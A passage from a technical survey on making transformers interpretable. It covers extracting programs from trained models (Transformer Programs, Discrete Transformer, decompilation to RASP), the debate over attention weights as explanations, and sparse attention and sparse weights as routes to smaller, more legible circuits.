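Accuracy at listing symbols by frequency rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. The program for classifying questions by topic shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while its accuracy fell slightly from 84.2% to 83.6%. The F1 score for entity recognition hardly changed, going from 75.8 to 75.1. The largest gain, from 66.8% to 91.8%, was for counting the symbols that occur equally often. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% on that task with the original method, so the gain may partly reflect a poor rerun of the older model. Longer inputs remained difficult. With 16 symbols and a maximum length of 16, accuracy was about 88% for sorting and 59% for reversal.

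Lai-Dang and colleagues define a line as an active rule, such as one branch of a condition, so their counts aren't comparable with those from 2023. The counts also don't measure how hard each rule is to apply. If a head uses only a table, the reader can tell from the query value what the head will look for. With a gate, the reader also has to work out $g$ and the scores. The new training scheme on its own cut the frequency program from 1,334 lines to 920 but lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.6%. The extra accuracy therefore seems to depend on the richer heads, which are harder to read.

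### Formulas in place of tables

In Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number. A head copies one number from one position to another. Small feed-forward units do all the arithmetic, each reading two numbers and producing one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. The feed-forward units have no finite list of possible inputs, so the researchers infer what each part does from its behaviour.

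For each attention head, they test two hypotheses on validation data: that the head nearly always attends a fixed number of positions back, or that it attends to the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. If one fits well enough, it becomes a line of code. For the feed-forward units, they record inputs and outputs, then use symbolic regression to search many candidate formulas for a short one that fits the data.

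A model that computes the parity of the last two bits shows what comes out. If $x$ is the current bit and $y$ the previous one, the extracted code amounts to:

$$v = 3.57\,(x - 0.41)(y - 0.41) - 0.61$$
$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,y$$

Few readers would recognise parity in this expression. Multiplying it out gives about $0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$, which rounds to $x + y - 2xy$. That formula is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Zhang and colleagues use algebra software for this final simplification, and most of the legibility comes from this step.

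MIPS is an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. On 24 tasks with whole numbers, the programs from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 and those from MIPS on 21. Neither method was fully accurate at dividing by three, simulating magnetism or checking brackets, where the Discrete Transformer's programs reached 67%, 2% and 98%. The other task the Discrete Transformer missed was binary addition, where its programs reached 99% and those from MIPS 100%. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, with a typical error below 0.01. MIPS can't represent continuous values.

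The benchmark suits the method, since all sequences had ten items and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express. On tasks that require memory, the model also sees the earlier outputs, so it presumably computes the parity of a whole sequence by combining the previous answer with the new bit, as a model can do with written steps.

One experiment shows that the same behaviour can have several correct programs. In a task that simulates a spring, the model normally learns to compute each output from the previous two outputs and the current input, as $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When the researchers hid the two previous outputs, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$. Applying the first rule to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting the result gives the second, so the two always agree, and only the model's internals show which one it uses.

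Spare capacity also lengthens the code. The program extracted from a model with four layers of four heads and four feed-forward units took 78 lines to add the last two numbers, and many of those lines copied the same value. A small penalty on the output weights cut it to 22. The programs from the other two models in that experiment shrank from 85 lines to 42 and from 96 to 34.

### Translating an ordinary transformer exactly

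The second route is to translate a trained model into a program without changing the model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers with softmax attention and then translated them into D-RASP, a version of RASP. D-RASP's `aggregate` operation takes softmax-weighted averages, so the translation doesn't have to make anything discrete.

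The translation works by keeping track of where each part of a vector came from. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$. Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ are one-hot codes for the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. If $Q$ and $K$ are a head's query and key matrices, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four terms:

$$t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j$$

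Each expression in brackets is a lookup table that a person can read. The first, for example, lists how strongly each token attends to every other token. The head's output also splits into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions. The tables are expressed in terms of tokens and positions, however many dimensions the model's vectors have. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the heads.

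Layer normalisation, the rescaling between layers, makes it harder to extract a program because it divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, so the contribution of one part depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant factor can replace this division with almost no effect on the model's behaviour. They cite earlier work in which language models lost little performance after fine-tuning to satisfy this assumption. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer computes.

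The exact program can be enormous. One model with a single layer translated into 56 lines, and one with four layers into 16,201,616. In a model with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable and the feed-forward layer then doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a table for every pair of variables it might compare, and these tables take about 16 million lines in the fourth layer alone.

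Huang and colleagues then prune connections by putting an adjustable gate on each one and training the gates to keep the output close to the original while leaving as few open as possible. They do this in stages, so they never have to write out all the lines. Where they can, they also replace learned tables with standard ones, such as "the key equals the query". They count a program as successful if it matches the model's answer at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

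Both models above had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and pruning reduced both to the same three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)     # share of each symbol so far
logits1    = project(a1)                  # larger share, higher score
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list means that the head spreads its attention evenly. Unique-hard attention could not run the first line, because it can't average.

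Decompiling a model trained to copy strings without repeated symbols gave a program with two attention steps. The first copies the previous token to each position. The second finds the position where the current token was copied as the previous token, and copies the token at that position. This is the same induction pattern as in the Transformer Program above. The decompiled version is a little easier to read because it expresses the first step as "one position back", while the Transformer Program uses a table of positions.

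The sorting program makes a discrete choice without discrete attention. The model writes the sorted list one number at a time. Its single head attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, so its output is a blend in which the correct next number has the largest share. The feed-forward layer then turns this blend into an almost one-hot code for that number.

### When the translation gives a short program

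Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that also worked on the longer inputs, based on a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. For each task, they took the model that generalised best.

| Tasks | Best model generalised | Short program found |
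|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithmic tasks | yes | 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks | no | 0 |
| 14 formal languages | yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | no | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

The models for the five formal languages without a short program were still 100% accurate on the longest inputs, so a model can generalise to long inputs without yielding a short program. One of these languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep, although the translation succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. All five models stopped behaving normally when the researchers replaced layer normalisation with a constant factor. These models may use a complicated algorithm that happens to generalise, or a simple one that the translation cannot express.

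The test was also harder for models that don't generalise, because a program had to reproduce their behaviour, including their errors, on inputs of up to 150 symbols. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. The method could then simplify three of them, but in the other three it still could not reduce whatever produced the correct answers on short inputs.

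Repeating the training with different random seeds also showed a looser connection between generalising and being decompilable than the table suggests. For a task that interleaves three majority problems, two of ten models could be decompiled although none generalised. For copying strings with repeated symbols but no repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. However, models that learned the same task often gave the same program. Ten models for finding the most frequent symbol had seven different circuits after pruning but only one program, because a program does not record which head or layer performs each step.

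After 1,400 training steps, a model for copying was 99.9% accurate on short inputs and 81% accurate on the longest ones, and the method found no program in it. The method did find one in the finished model, whose accuracy was barely higher on short inputs, at 100%, but had risen to 99% on the longest.

All of these are small models that do one task each. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but might contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest.

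### Programs that imitate attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied pretrained language models one attention head at a time. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head attended in a set of simple stories and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention pattern from the text alone. Each function was then revised once, based on its best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

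To score a program, they divided the overlap between the predicted and real weights by their combined extent:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is $0.7/1.3 = 0.54$. When each head could use the best program written for any head in the same model, the mean scores were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. Because the weights in each row sum to 1, a score of 69% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place, and a score of 61% means about 76%.

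A program can score high without explaining much. In GPT-2, many heads in the early layers matched programs that attend mainly to the first token, which heads often do by default. The programs were also not very specific to the heads they were written for. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, a program written for a different head fitted better than the head's own.

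Hayes and colleagues then replaced real attention patterns with the ones the programs predicted, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. On the collection of stories used to write the programs, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before they had replaced even 10% of the heads, so the details of the patterns mattered. On six question-answering benchmarks, the models did about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced.

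But many of these heads may hardly matter. When the researchers deleted the same heads instead of replacing them, benchmark results were nearly the same until about half the heads were deleted in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, was better with programs than with deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The evidence that the programs capture useful behaviour therefore comes mostly from perplexity and from heads further down the list.

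Each program also replaces only a head's attention pattern, so a reader learns which tokens the head attends to but not what information it passes on. A model with a quarter of its heads replaced is still mostly an ordinary neural network.

### Discreteness or a simple algorithm?

Constrained and ordinary models both learned the induction pattern, and both gave short programs for it, so a readable program doesn't require discrete attention. Training with hard attention also produced the sorting program made of hints, so discrete attention doesn't guarantee a readable program either. These results suggest that readability depends more on whether the model has learned a simple algorithm than on whether its attention is discrete.

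The evidence for this is indirect, because the two routes differ in more than their attention. The Transformer Program for sorting had to fill every output position at once, for inputs of at most 8 symbols. The soft-attention model wrote one number at a time and could use its earlier outputs, so at each step it only needed to find the next larger number. It also trained on inputs of up to 50 numbers, where rules such as "a 4 probably goes in the middle" are of little use. The frequency tasks also differ: one requires a full ranking, the other only the most frequent symbol. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same data and compare the shortest programs that reproduce each one equally well, but none of these studies did this.

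Discreteness guarantees that every Transformer Program can be converted to code that computes exactly what the model does, including errors such as the wrong table entry for position 9. Decompilation may find no program, as with parity, and a program that passes its test can still disagree with the model on up to 10% of inputs, which could include the rare failures someone is looking for. The Discrete Transformer lies in between, because its attention is discrete but its extracted rules and formulas only fit the model's observed behaviour.

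An exact translation can still be unreadable. If the assumption about layer normalisation holds exactly, the translation with 16,201,616 lines is as exact as any Transformer Program, but nobody could read it. The three lines that replaced it are useful because a person can predict from them what the model will do. The number of lines is only a rough guide to how easily a person can do this, because spare heads add lines and a single line of D-RASP may contain a table of 150 by 150 numbers. A direct test would give people a program and ask them to predict its output on new inputs, but none of these studies reports one.

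Friedman and colleagues suggest reading a large program as a collection of separate features, each understandable by itself, but acknowledge that the whole can still be complicated and unintuitive. This is enough for some purposes. With the 635-line sorting program and a debugger, a reader can find out why the model put a 4 in fifth place on a particular input, but they would probably have to run the program to know how it will sort the next list.

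## Whether sparse attention makes language models easier to read

Nobody has turned a whole language model into a readable program. A less ambitious approach keeps the model and removes most of its attention weights, in the hope that people can trace the rest. This assumes that attention weights are worth reading, which researchers have disputed since 2019.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

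Early papers on attention often included heat maps of the attention weights. If a classifier labelled a film review negative and attended mostly to the word "dull", the map seemed to explain the decision. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) recounts how this practice was criticised. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that those measures are not ground truth either, so a weak correlation does not rule out attention as an explanation. But they also trained new models to attend differently from an existing one, with little loss of accuracy. Meister and colleagues suspect that the new models had moved the information to other positions.

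*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that an attention pattern can match what people expect without faithfully reflecting how the model works. In early ablation experiments, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important. Some heads with lower average attention picked out rare words and were essential for unusual inputs.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of this work used models that read a whole text and classify it. The results may therefore not apply to models that generate text.

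### Which words a sparse pattern points to

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparser attention would make the heat maps more trustworthy. Their classifiers used a recurrent network or a transformer to turn the text into one vector per word, then combined the vectors in a final attention step. With sparsemax, this step might select three vectors out of 200, but that singles out three words only if each vector mainly represents its own word.

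The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each word influenced each vector. They scored the spread of this influence from 0, where one word has all of it, to 1, where all words have an equal share. For transformers classifying film reviews, the average score was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 200-word review, these scores are equivalent to influence spread evenly over about 56 and 45 words. The lowest average in any of their tests was 0.46, equivalent to about 11 words.

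In a second test, influence on the final prediction was spread widely over the words under every attention rule. According to the paper, sparser attention spread the influence further, but the paper's negative correlation seems to mean the opposite. In a third test, on film reviews, attention weights agreed less with the importance of the words as attention became sparser.

Meister and colleagues conclude that sparse attention may identify the vectors that matter, but not a small set of words. They also suggest that sparsity encourages a model to mix more of the text into each vector. Their first test gives this idea little support, because influence was slightly more concentrated with sparsemax in five of six comparisons.

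Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had reached a more favourable view with a different test. They showed a reader only the words that a recurrent classifier attended to, in shuffled order, and asked the reader to guess the classifier's decision. When the reader was a simple linear model, sparse attention did about as well as softmax on film reviews and better on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, readers saw the whole second sentence and the words the classifier attended to in the first.

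Treviso and Martins also tested people, with two annotators and 200 examples per task. The table shows how often they guessed the classifier's decision.

| Words shown | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, highest weights | 89.3% (5 words) | 72.0% (4 words) |
| Sparsemax, highest weights | 89.0% (5 words) | 68.3% (4 words) |
| Sparsemax, all nonzero weights | 87.8% (13 words) | 72.3% (8 words) |
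| Entmax, all nonzero weights | 86.5% (27 words) | 75.3% (13 words) |

Sparse attention gave people no advantage on film reviews. On SNLI it helped only when people saw two or three times as many words. With 400 judgements per figure, a gap of three points could be chance. The softmax, sparsemax and entmax classifiers also differ, so Treviso and Martins warn against comparing these success rates directly. Sparse attention has a clearer advantage in practice, since the model itself determines how many words to show.

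The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. A person who sees "dull" and "waste" will guess that the review was negative, whether or not the classifier relied on those words. If the review says "not dull at all", the vector at "dull" may already include information from "not" by the time the classifier applies attention. The classifier can then correctly attend to "dull" and answer "positive", but a reader who sees only that word would guess wrong. In a language model with dozens of layers, the vector at each position has had many more opportunities to take in information from other words.

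Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied a task without this mixing. Each input was a set of nine small pictures. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and only that picture determined the right answer. The model scored each picture separately. Softmax gave the relevant picture the highest score in 80% of cases and sparsemax in 91%, with accuracy at about 95% for both. But sparsemax had no advantage in a simpler artificial task (77% against 78%), or when attention combined features from a hidden layer instead of the pictures themselves (86% for both). Hard attention found the right picture in 88% of cases, but its accuracy was lower, at 92%.

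Pandey and colleagues also show how a model can give right answers while attending to the wrong thing. In one artificial example with three classes, the model learned to give the second class a lower attention score than the irrelevant background. The resulting blend resembled neither the first nor the third class, so the classifier correctly answered "second". The model made no errors, yet it attended to the relevant part in only about two-thirds of cases.

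### Attention patterns that hide the algorithm

The problem remains even when researchers know exactly what the task requires. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues studied models that continue strings of brackets nested up to a limited depth. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last bracket still open. The obvious method is for a head to attend to that bracket, and some earlier researchers had found heads that did so.

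Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention. The first layer gives each bracket a vector that encodes its type and depth. The second layer adds these vectors in equal proportions, and matching brackets cancel out. In the string `( [ ] {`, for example, every bracket gets a weight of one quarter. The contributions of `[` and `]` cancel, which leaves `(` at depth 1 and `{` at depth 2. A feed-forward network picks the deeper one and predicts `}`. The attention pattern would be the same for any other string of four brackets, so it doesn't show how the model reached its prediction.

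Models trained on the same task can also learn different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. They then compared pairs of models by summing the squared differences between their second-layer attention patterns on a 16-bracket string. The average was 2.20 for models with position vectors and 2.27 for models without them, against 2.85 for random patterns. Most patterns did not pick out the last open bracket. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to encode only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so restricting the rest of the model can make attention more consistent.

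Unique-hard attention cannot average, so it would rule out the uniform solution, but the remaining attention patterns might not be the obvious ones. The theorem is a reason not to interpret one component by itself. Huang and colleagues, whose decompiler appears in the previous section, translated whole models and recovered short programs for several bracket languages.

Similar attention patterns are also weak evidence that two models work alike. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models on the same inputs and found that one model's attention scores predicted 75% to 98% of the variance in another's. The models were much less alike in the direction their outputs shifted when a piece of the input was removed.

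### Closing most of the edges in a trained model

These results are a reason to test sparse attention by intervening on whole circuits. Draye and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B in work first released in December 2025. They treat every pair of positions in every attention head as a possible edge along which information can flow. Their method takes a trained model and trains it further to close as many edges as possible.

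Each edge gets a gate $A_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1, and the head multiplies its softmax weights by these gates:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

If the weights are 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03, as in the first section, and only the gate at position 1 is open, the head uses 0.53, 0, 0 and 0. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head can close all its gates and contribute nothing. During training, the model samples the gates and gets a gradient from Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimate.

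Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss, CE, near a chosen target $\tau$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \left[\sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\right]$$

$|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The factor $\lambda$ automatically grows when the loss is above the target, which shifts the emphasis of training to prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below it, which shifts the emphasis to closing gates. The designer chooses how much performance to give up, and training determines how sparse the model can be at that level. Lei and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of constraint in SPARTAN, a model that represents its environment as a set of objects.

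| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The targets correspond to an increase in perplexity of about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo-7B. The original models seem not to have had the extra training, so the comparison may understate how much sparsity hurts performance. The sparse OLMo-7B also stayed close to the original on several benchmarks. Training used a single GPU for each model and took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo-7B.

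The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of positions. In a 64-token text, a token can attend to 32.5 positions on average, counting itself. If the percentages are shares of these allowed pairs, each GPT-2 head attends to an average of 0.07 positions per token, or about ten edges per token across all 144 heads. In OLMo-7B, the average is 1.1 positions per head, close to the one position that unique-hard attention selects. Because these are averages, a head can still have several open gates for one token, and it then blends their values with continuous weights.

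A closed gate also doesn't remove a position completely. Softmax computes its weights before the gates apply, so the scores of closed positions still affect the weights on open ones. If the second score in the example rose from 1.5 to 1.9, the weight on position 1 would fall from 0.53 to 0.46, even with the gate at position 2 closed.

### Fewer heads and edges per task

The clearest example is a toy model that adds two-digit numbers. Attention spreads over many positions in the ordinary version, while in the sparse version each digit of the answer attends to the two digits that are added to produce it. The next layer attends to the carried digit only when there is one. A person can recognise the addition method taught in school from the attention pattern alone.

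Draye and colleagues measured how many heads or edges a language model needs for a task. They ranked these components by the effect of replacing their activations, then added them in order until they reproduced 90% of the full model's score gap between right and wrong answers. A copying task required 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Heads in the sparse model also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to a single position a fixed distance back.

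The other tasks for GPT-2 were completing a sentence with the right name and choosing an end year later than a given start year. In the name task, if the text said that John and Emma were at the office and John gave a pen to someone, the model should continue with "Emma". OLMo-7B had a longer version of the name task and also had to find a function's argument to complete its documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads but 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Most of the simplification therefore happened within heads, which needed far fewer pairs of positions.

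These counts came from 20 prompts per task, with a separate ranking for each prompt. Draye and colleagues also tried one ranking for the whole task, which is closer to what a reader wants from a general explanation, and the sparse circuits were still generally smaller. Both methods rely on ablation, and Geng and colleagues have shown that ablation sometimes gives the worse of two circuits a better score.

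Sparse training also changes how the model computes its answers. On the name and year tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by only 40–50%. For individual edges, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. A circuit from the sparse model is therefore poor evidence about how the original works, and a developer who wants a more readable model would have to deploy the sparse one.

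The default attention to the first token, which makes ordinary heads ambiguous to read, mostly disappeared. In the sparse GPT-2, it fell sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer onwards. A head that isn't needed can close its gates instead of attending to the first token.

### Following features through attention

Even when we know which edges are open, we still need to find out what information passes along them. To study this, Draye and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used it to build attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature influences others on a particular prompt.

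When the two features are at different positions, their connection must pass through attention. The researchers blocked each component to measure how much of the connection passes through it. If the total influence is 10 and falls to 6 when they block one pair of positions in one head, that pair accounts for 4. Ordinary attention leaves a very large number of pairs to test, but the sparse model's closed edges need no testing. Their score is exactly zero because this method holds all attention weights fixed. Skipping them cut the time per graph from hours to minutes.

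Across ten graphs, the sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a typical connection. For example, both models complete `The opposite of "large" is "` with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the influence from the features at "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original.

The researchers could then ask why those five heads attend to "large". The main query features respond to text inside quotation marks, and the main key features relate to size and opposition, so the position of "large" already carries information about the word "opposite" two places earlier. The features make visible the mixing that troubled Meister and colleagues. The heads' value and output matrices then turn the representation of "large" into that of "small".

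The explanation depends heavily on the transcoder. Its replacement score, a standard measure of how much of the model's computation the features account for, was 0.82 on this prompt, which leaves nearly a fifth unexplained. Pruning reduced the graph from 459 features to 82, which the researchers sorted into four main groups. The group names can make the features seem more precise than they are. One feature in the "opposite" group responds to the word "wider" in every example given, including "the wider region". A reader who knew only the group's name would probably mispredict when that feature is active.

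### Longer texts and human readers

The circuit results come from short prompts, and it is unclear how well they would apply to long documents. In a preliminary experiment, Draye and colleagues trained sparse and ordinary versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding a piece of information hidden in a long text, it scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the ordinary version.

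At that length, however, 0.4% leaves about 16 positions per head to read for an average token, compared with roughly one in OLMo-7B. The experiment tested only retrieval and did not look for circuits, and the researchers consider interpretability at 64,000 tokens or more an open problem.

No outside team appears to have replicated these results. In their survey, Barez and colleagues, including Draye, list the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the method's main limitation. Draye and colleagues leave open whether training with the penalty from the start would produce different or simpler circuits.

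*Self-Ablating Transformers*, a 2025 workshop paper, studied small language models built to select a limited number of their neurons and attention units to keep active. The models' circuits became more localised even though the models became less sparse overall, which suggests that total sparsity may be the wrong thing to measure.

Circuit size is also only an indirect measure of how well people understand a model. A circuit with nine heads gives a reader less to check than one with 61, but each of the nine may still be hard to interpret. Draye and colleagues did not test whether people could predict what either model would do on new prompts, or after a change to one of its edges. Treviso and Martins ran a version of this test with people, and on film reviews their readers did no better with sparse attention than with the five words that softmax weighted most.

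## Sparse weights, sparse neurons and expert routing

Discrete attention would leave most of a language model as hard to read as before, because it does not change the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers has 3,072 neurons, and every neuron takes input from all 768 numbers in the vector at its position and adds something to all 768. These connections use about 4.7 million weights per layer, twice as many as an attention layer, and almost none are zero. Draye and colleagues therefore still needed a transcoder to trace features through their GPT-2 with sparse attention.

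Researchers have tried to make the rest of the network sparse too:

| Approach | What is zero | Does it change with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | most connections in the network | no |
| Sparse neurons | the output of most neurons | yes |
| Expert routing | the output of whole blocks of neurons | yes |

A reader can ignore a missing connection for all inputs. They can also ignore an inactive neuron or block for the current token, but it may be active for the next one.

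### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models at OpenAI on Python code generated by other language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell from 100% to its target over the first half of training, and the target was about one weight in 1,000 for the sparsest models.

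The program still calculates gradients for weights at zero, unlike sparsemax, which gives no gradient to the positions it drops. A zeroed weight can therefore return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. The models' activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero. One part of the models stays dense, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

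To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote, depending on how the string began. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. Each node in the circuit is a neuron, a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, or a single number within a query, key or value. The edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

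The search learns a yes-or-no mask over the nodes, using a gradient estimate much like the straight-through method. It fixes nodes outside the circuit at their average value over the training data and uses the same mask for every prompt and position. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

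Part of this difference could be arithmetic, because any group of nodes has fewer edges between them when most weights are zero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found something like this in a vision transformer after 70% or 90% of its weights were pruned. The circuits for recognising classes of image had three to nine times fewer weights, but they did not take up a smaller share of the surviving weights, and at equal fidelity they were slightly larger. Training a model to be sparse seems to simplify circuits more than pruning does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on children's stories and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

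### A circuit that closes quotes

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The tokeniser joins an opening bracket and a quote mark into one token, so the string begins with either `('` or `("`. The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers at each position. One detects an opening quote of either type. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. For the text `print('hello`, the values are roughly as follows:

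| | `print` | `('` | `hello` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quote type | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In a later layer, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies −1 to the last position, where a negative number makes `')` more likely and a positive number makes `")` more likely. The query is almost constant. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant on all kinds of training text, the model's loss barely changed.

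The head uses ordinary softmax attention but effectively makes a single lookup. A reader can understand the lookup because the meanings of the key and value are also visible, which a discrete attention pattern alone would not reveal. This description covers only this task, which uses 9 of the 41 edges connecting the circuit's main components to the rest of the network. A later section describes solver checks of quote-closing circuits.

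### Predicting a failure

In another task, the model must close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is nested inside another. One head averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far and stores the result as the nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold, so the model outputs `]]` only when the average is high. Unique-hard attention could not compute this average, because each head would read from only one position.

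Anyone who understands this method can predict how it will fail. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. But two among 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. It does, even without pruning, and so do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment has the opposite effect and makes the model close a flat list with `]]`.

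These predictions are better evidence of legibility than the circuit's size, because they concern new inputs and could have been wrong. But Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and chose those three because they looked simple. The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

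### Sparser or larger models

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

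Wider models might therefore recover the lost capability, but so far this has worked only at small scale. Gao and colleagues report that it remains difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. For comparison, GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 124 million weights. Concepts in the sparse models are also still spread over several nodes that have other functions, especially in harder tasks.

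### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori's replication also tested whether the pruned circuits are faithful to the intact model. In one task, the model continues sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the intact model would not be expected to do this task. The real task was easier, needing about 10 nodes, but pruning can evidently build a mechanism out of parts that the model uses for other purposes.

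Pruning can also hide a discrete-looking choice. In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the intact model does not attend selectively to the name.

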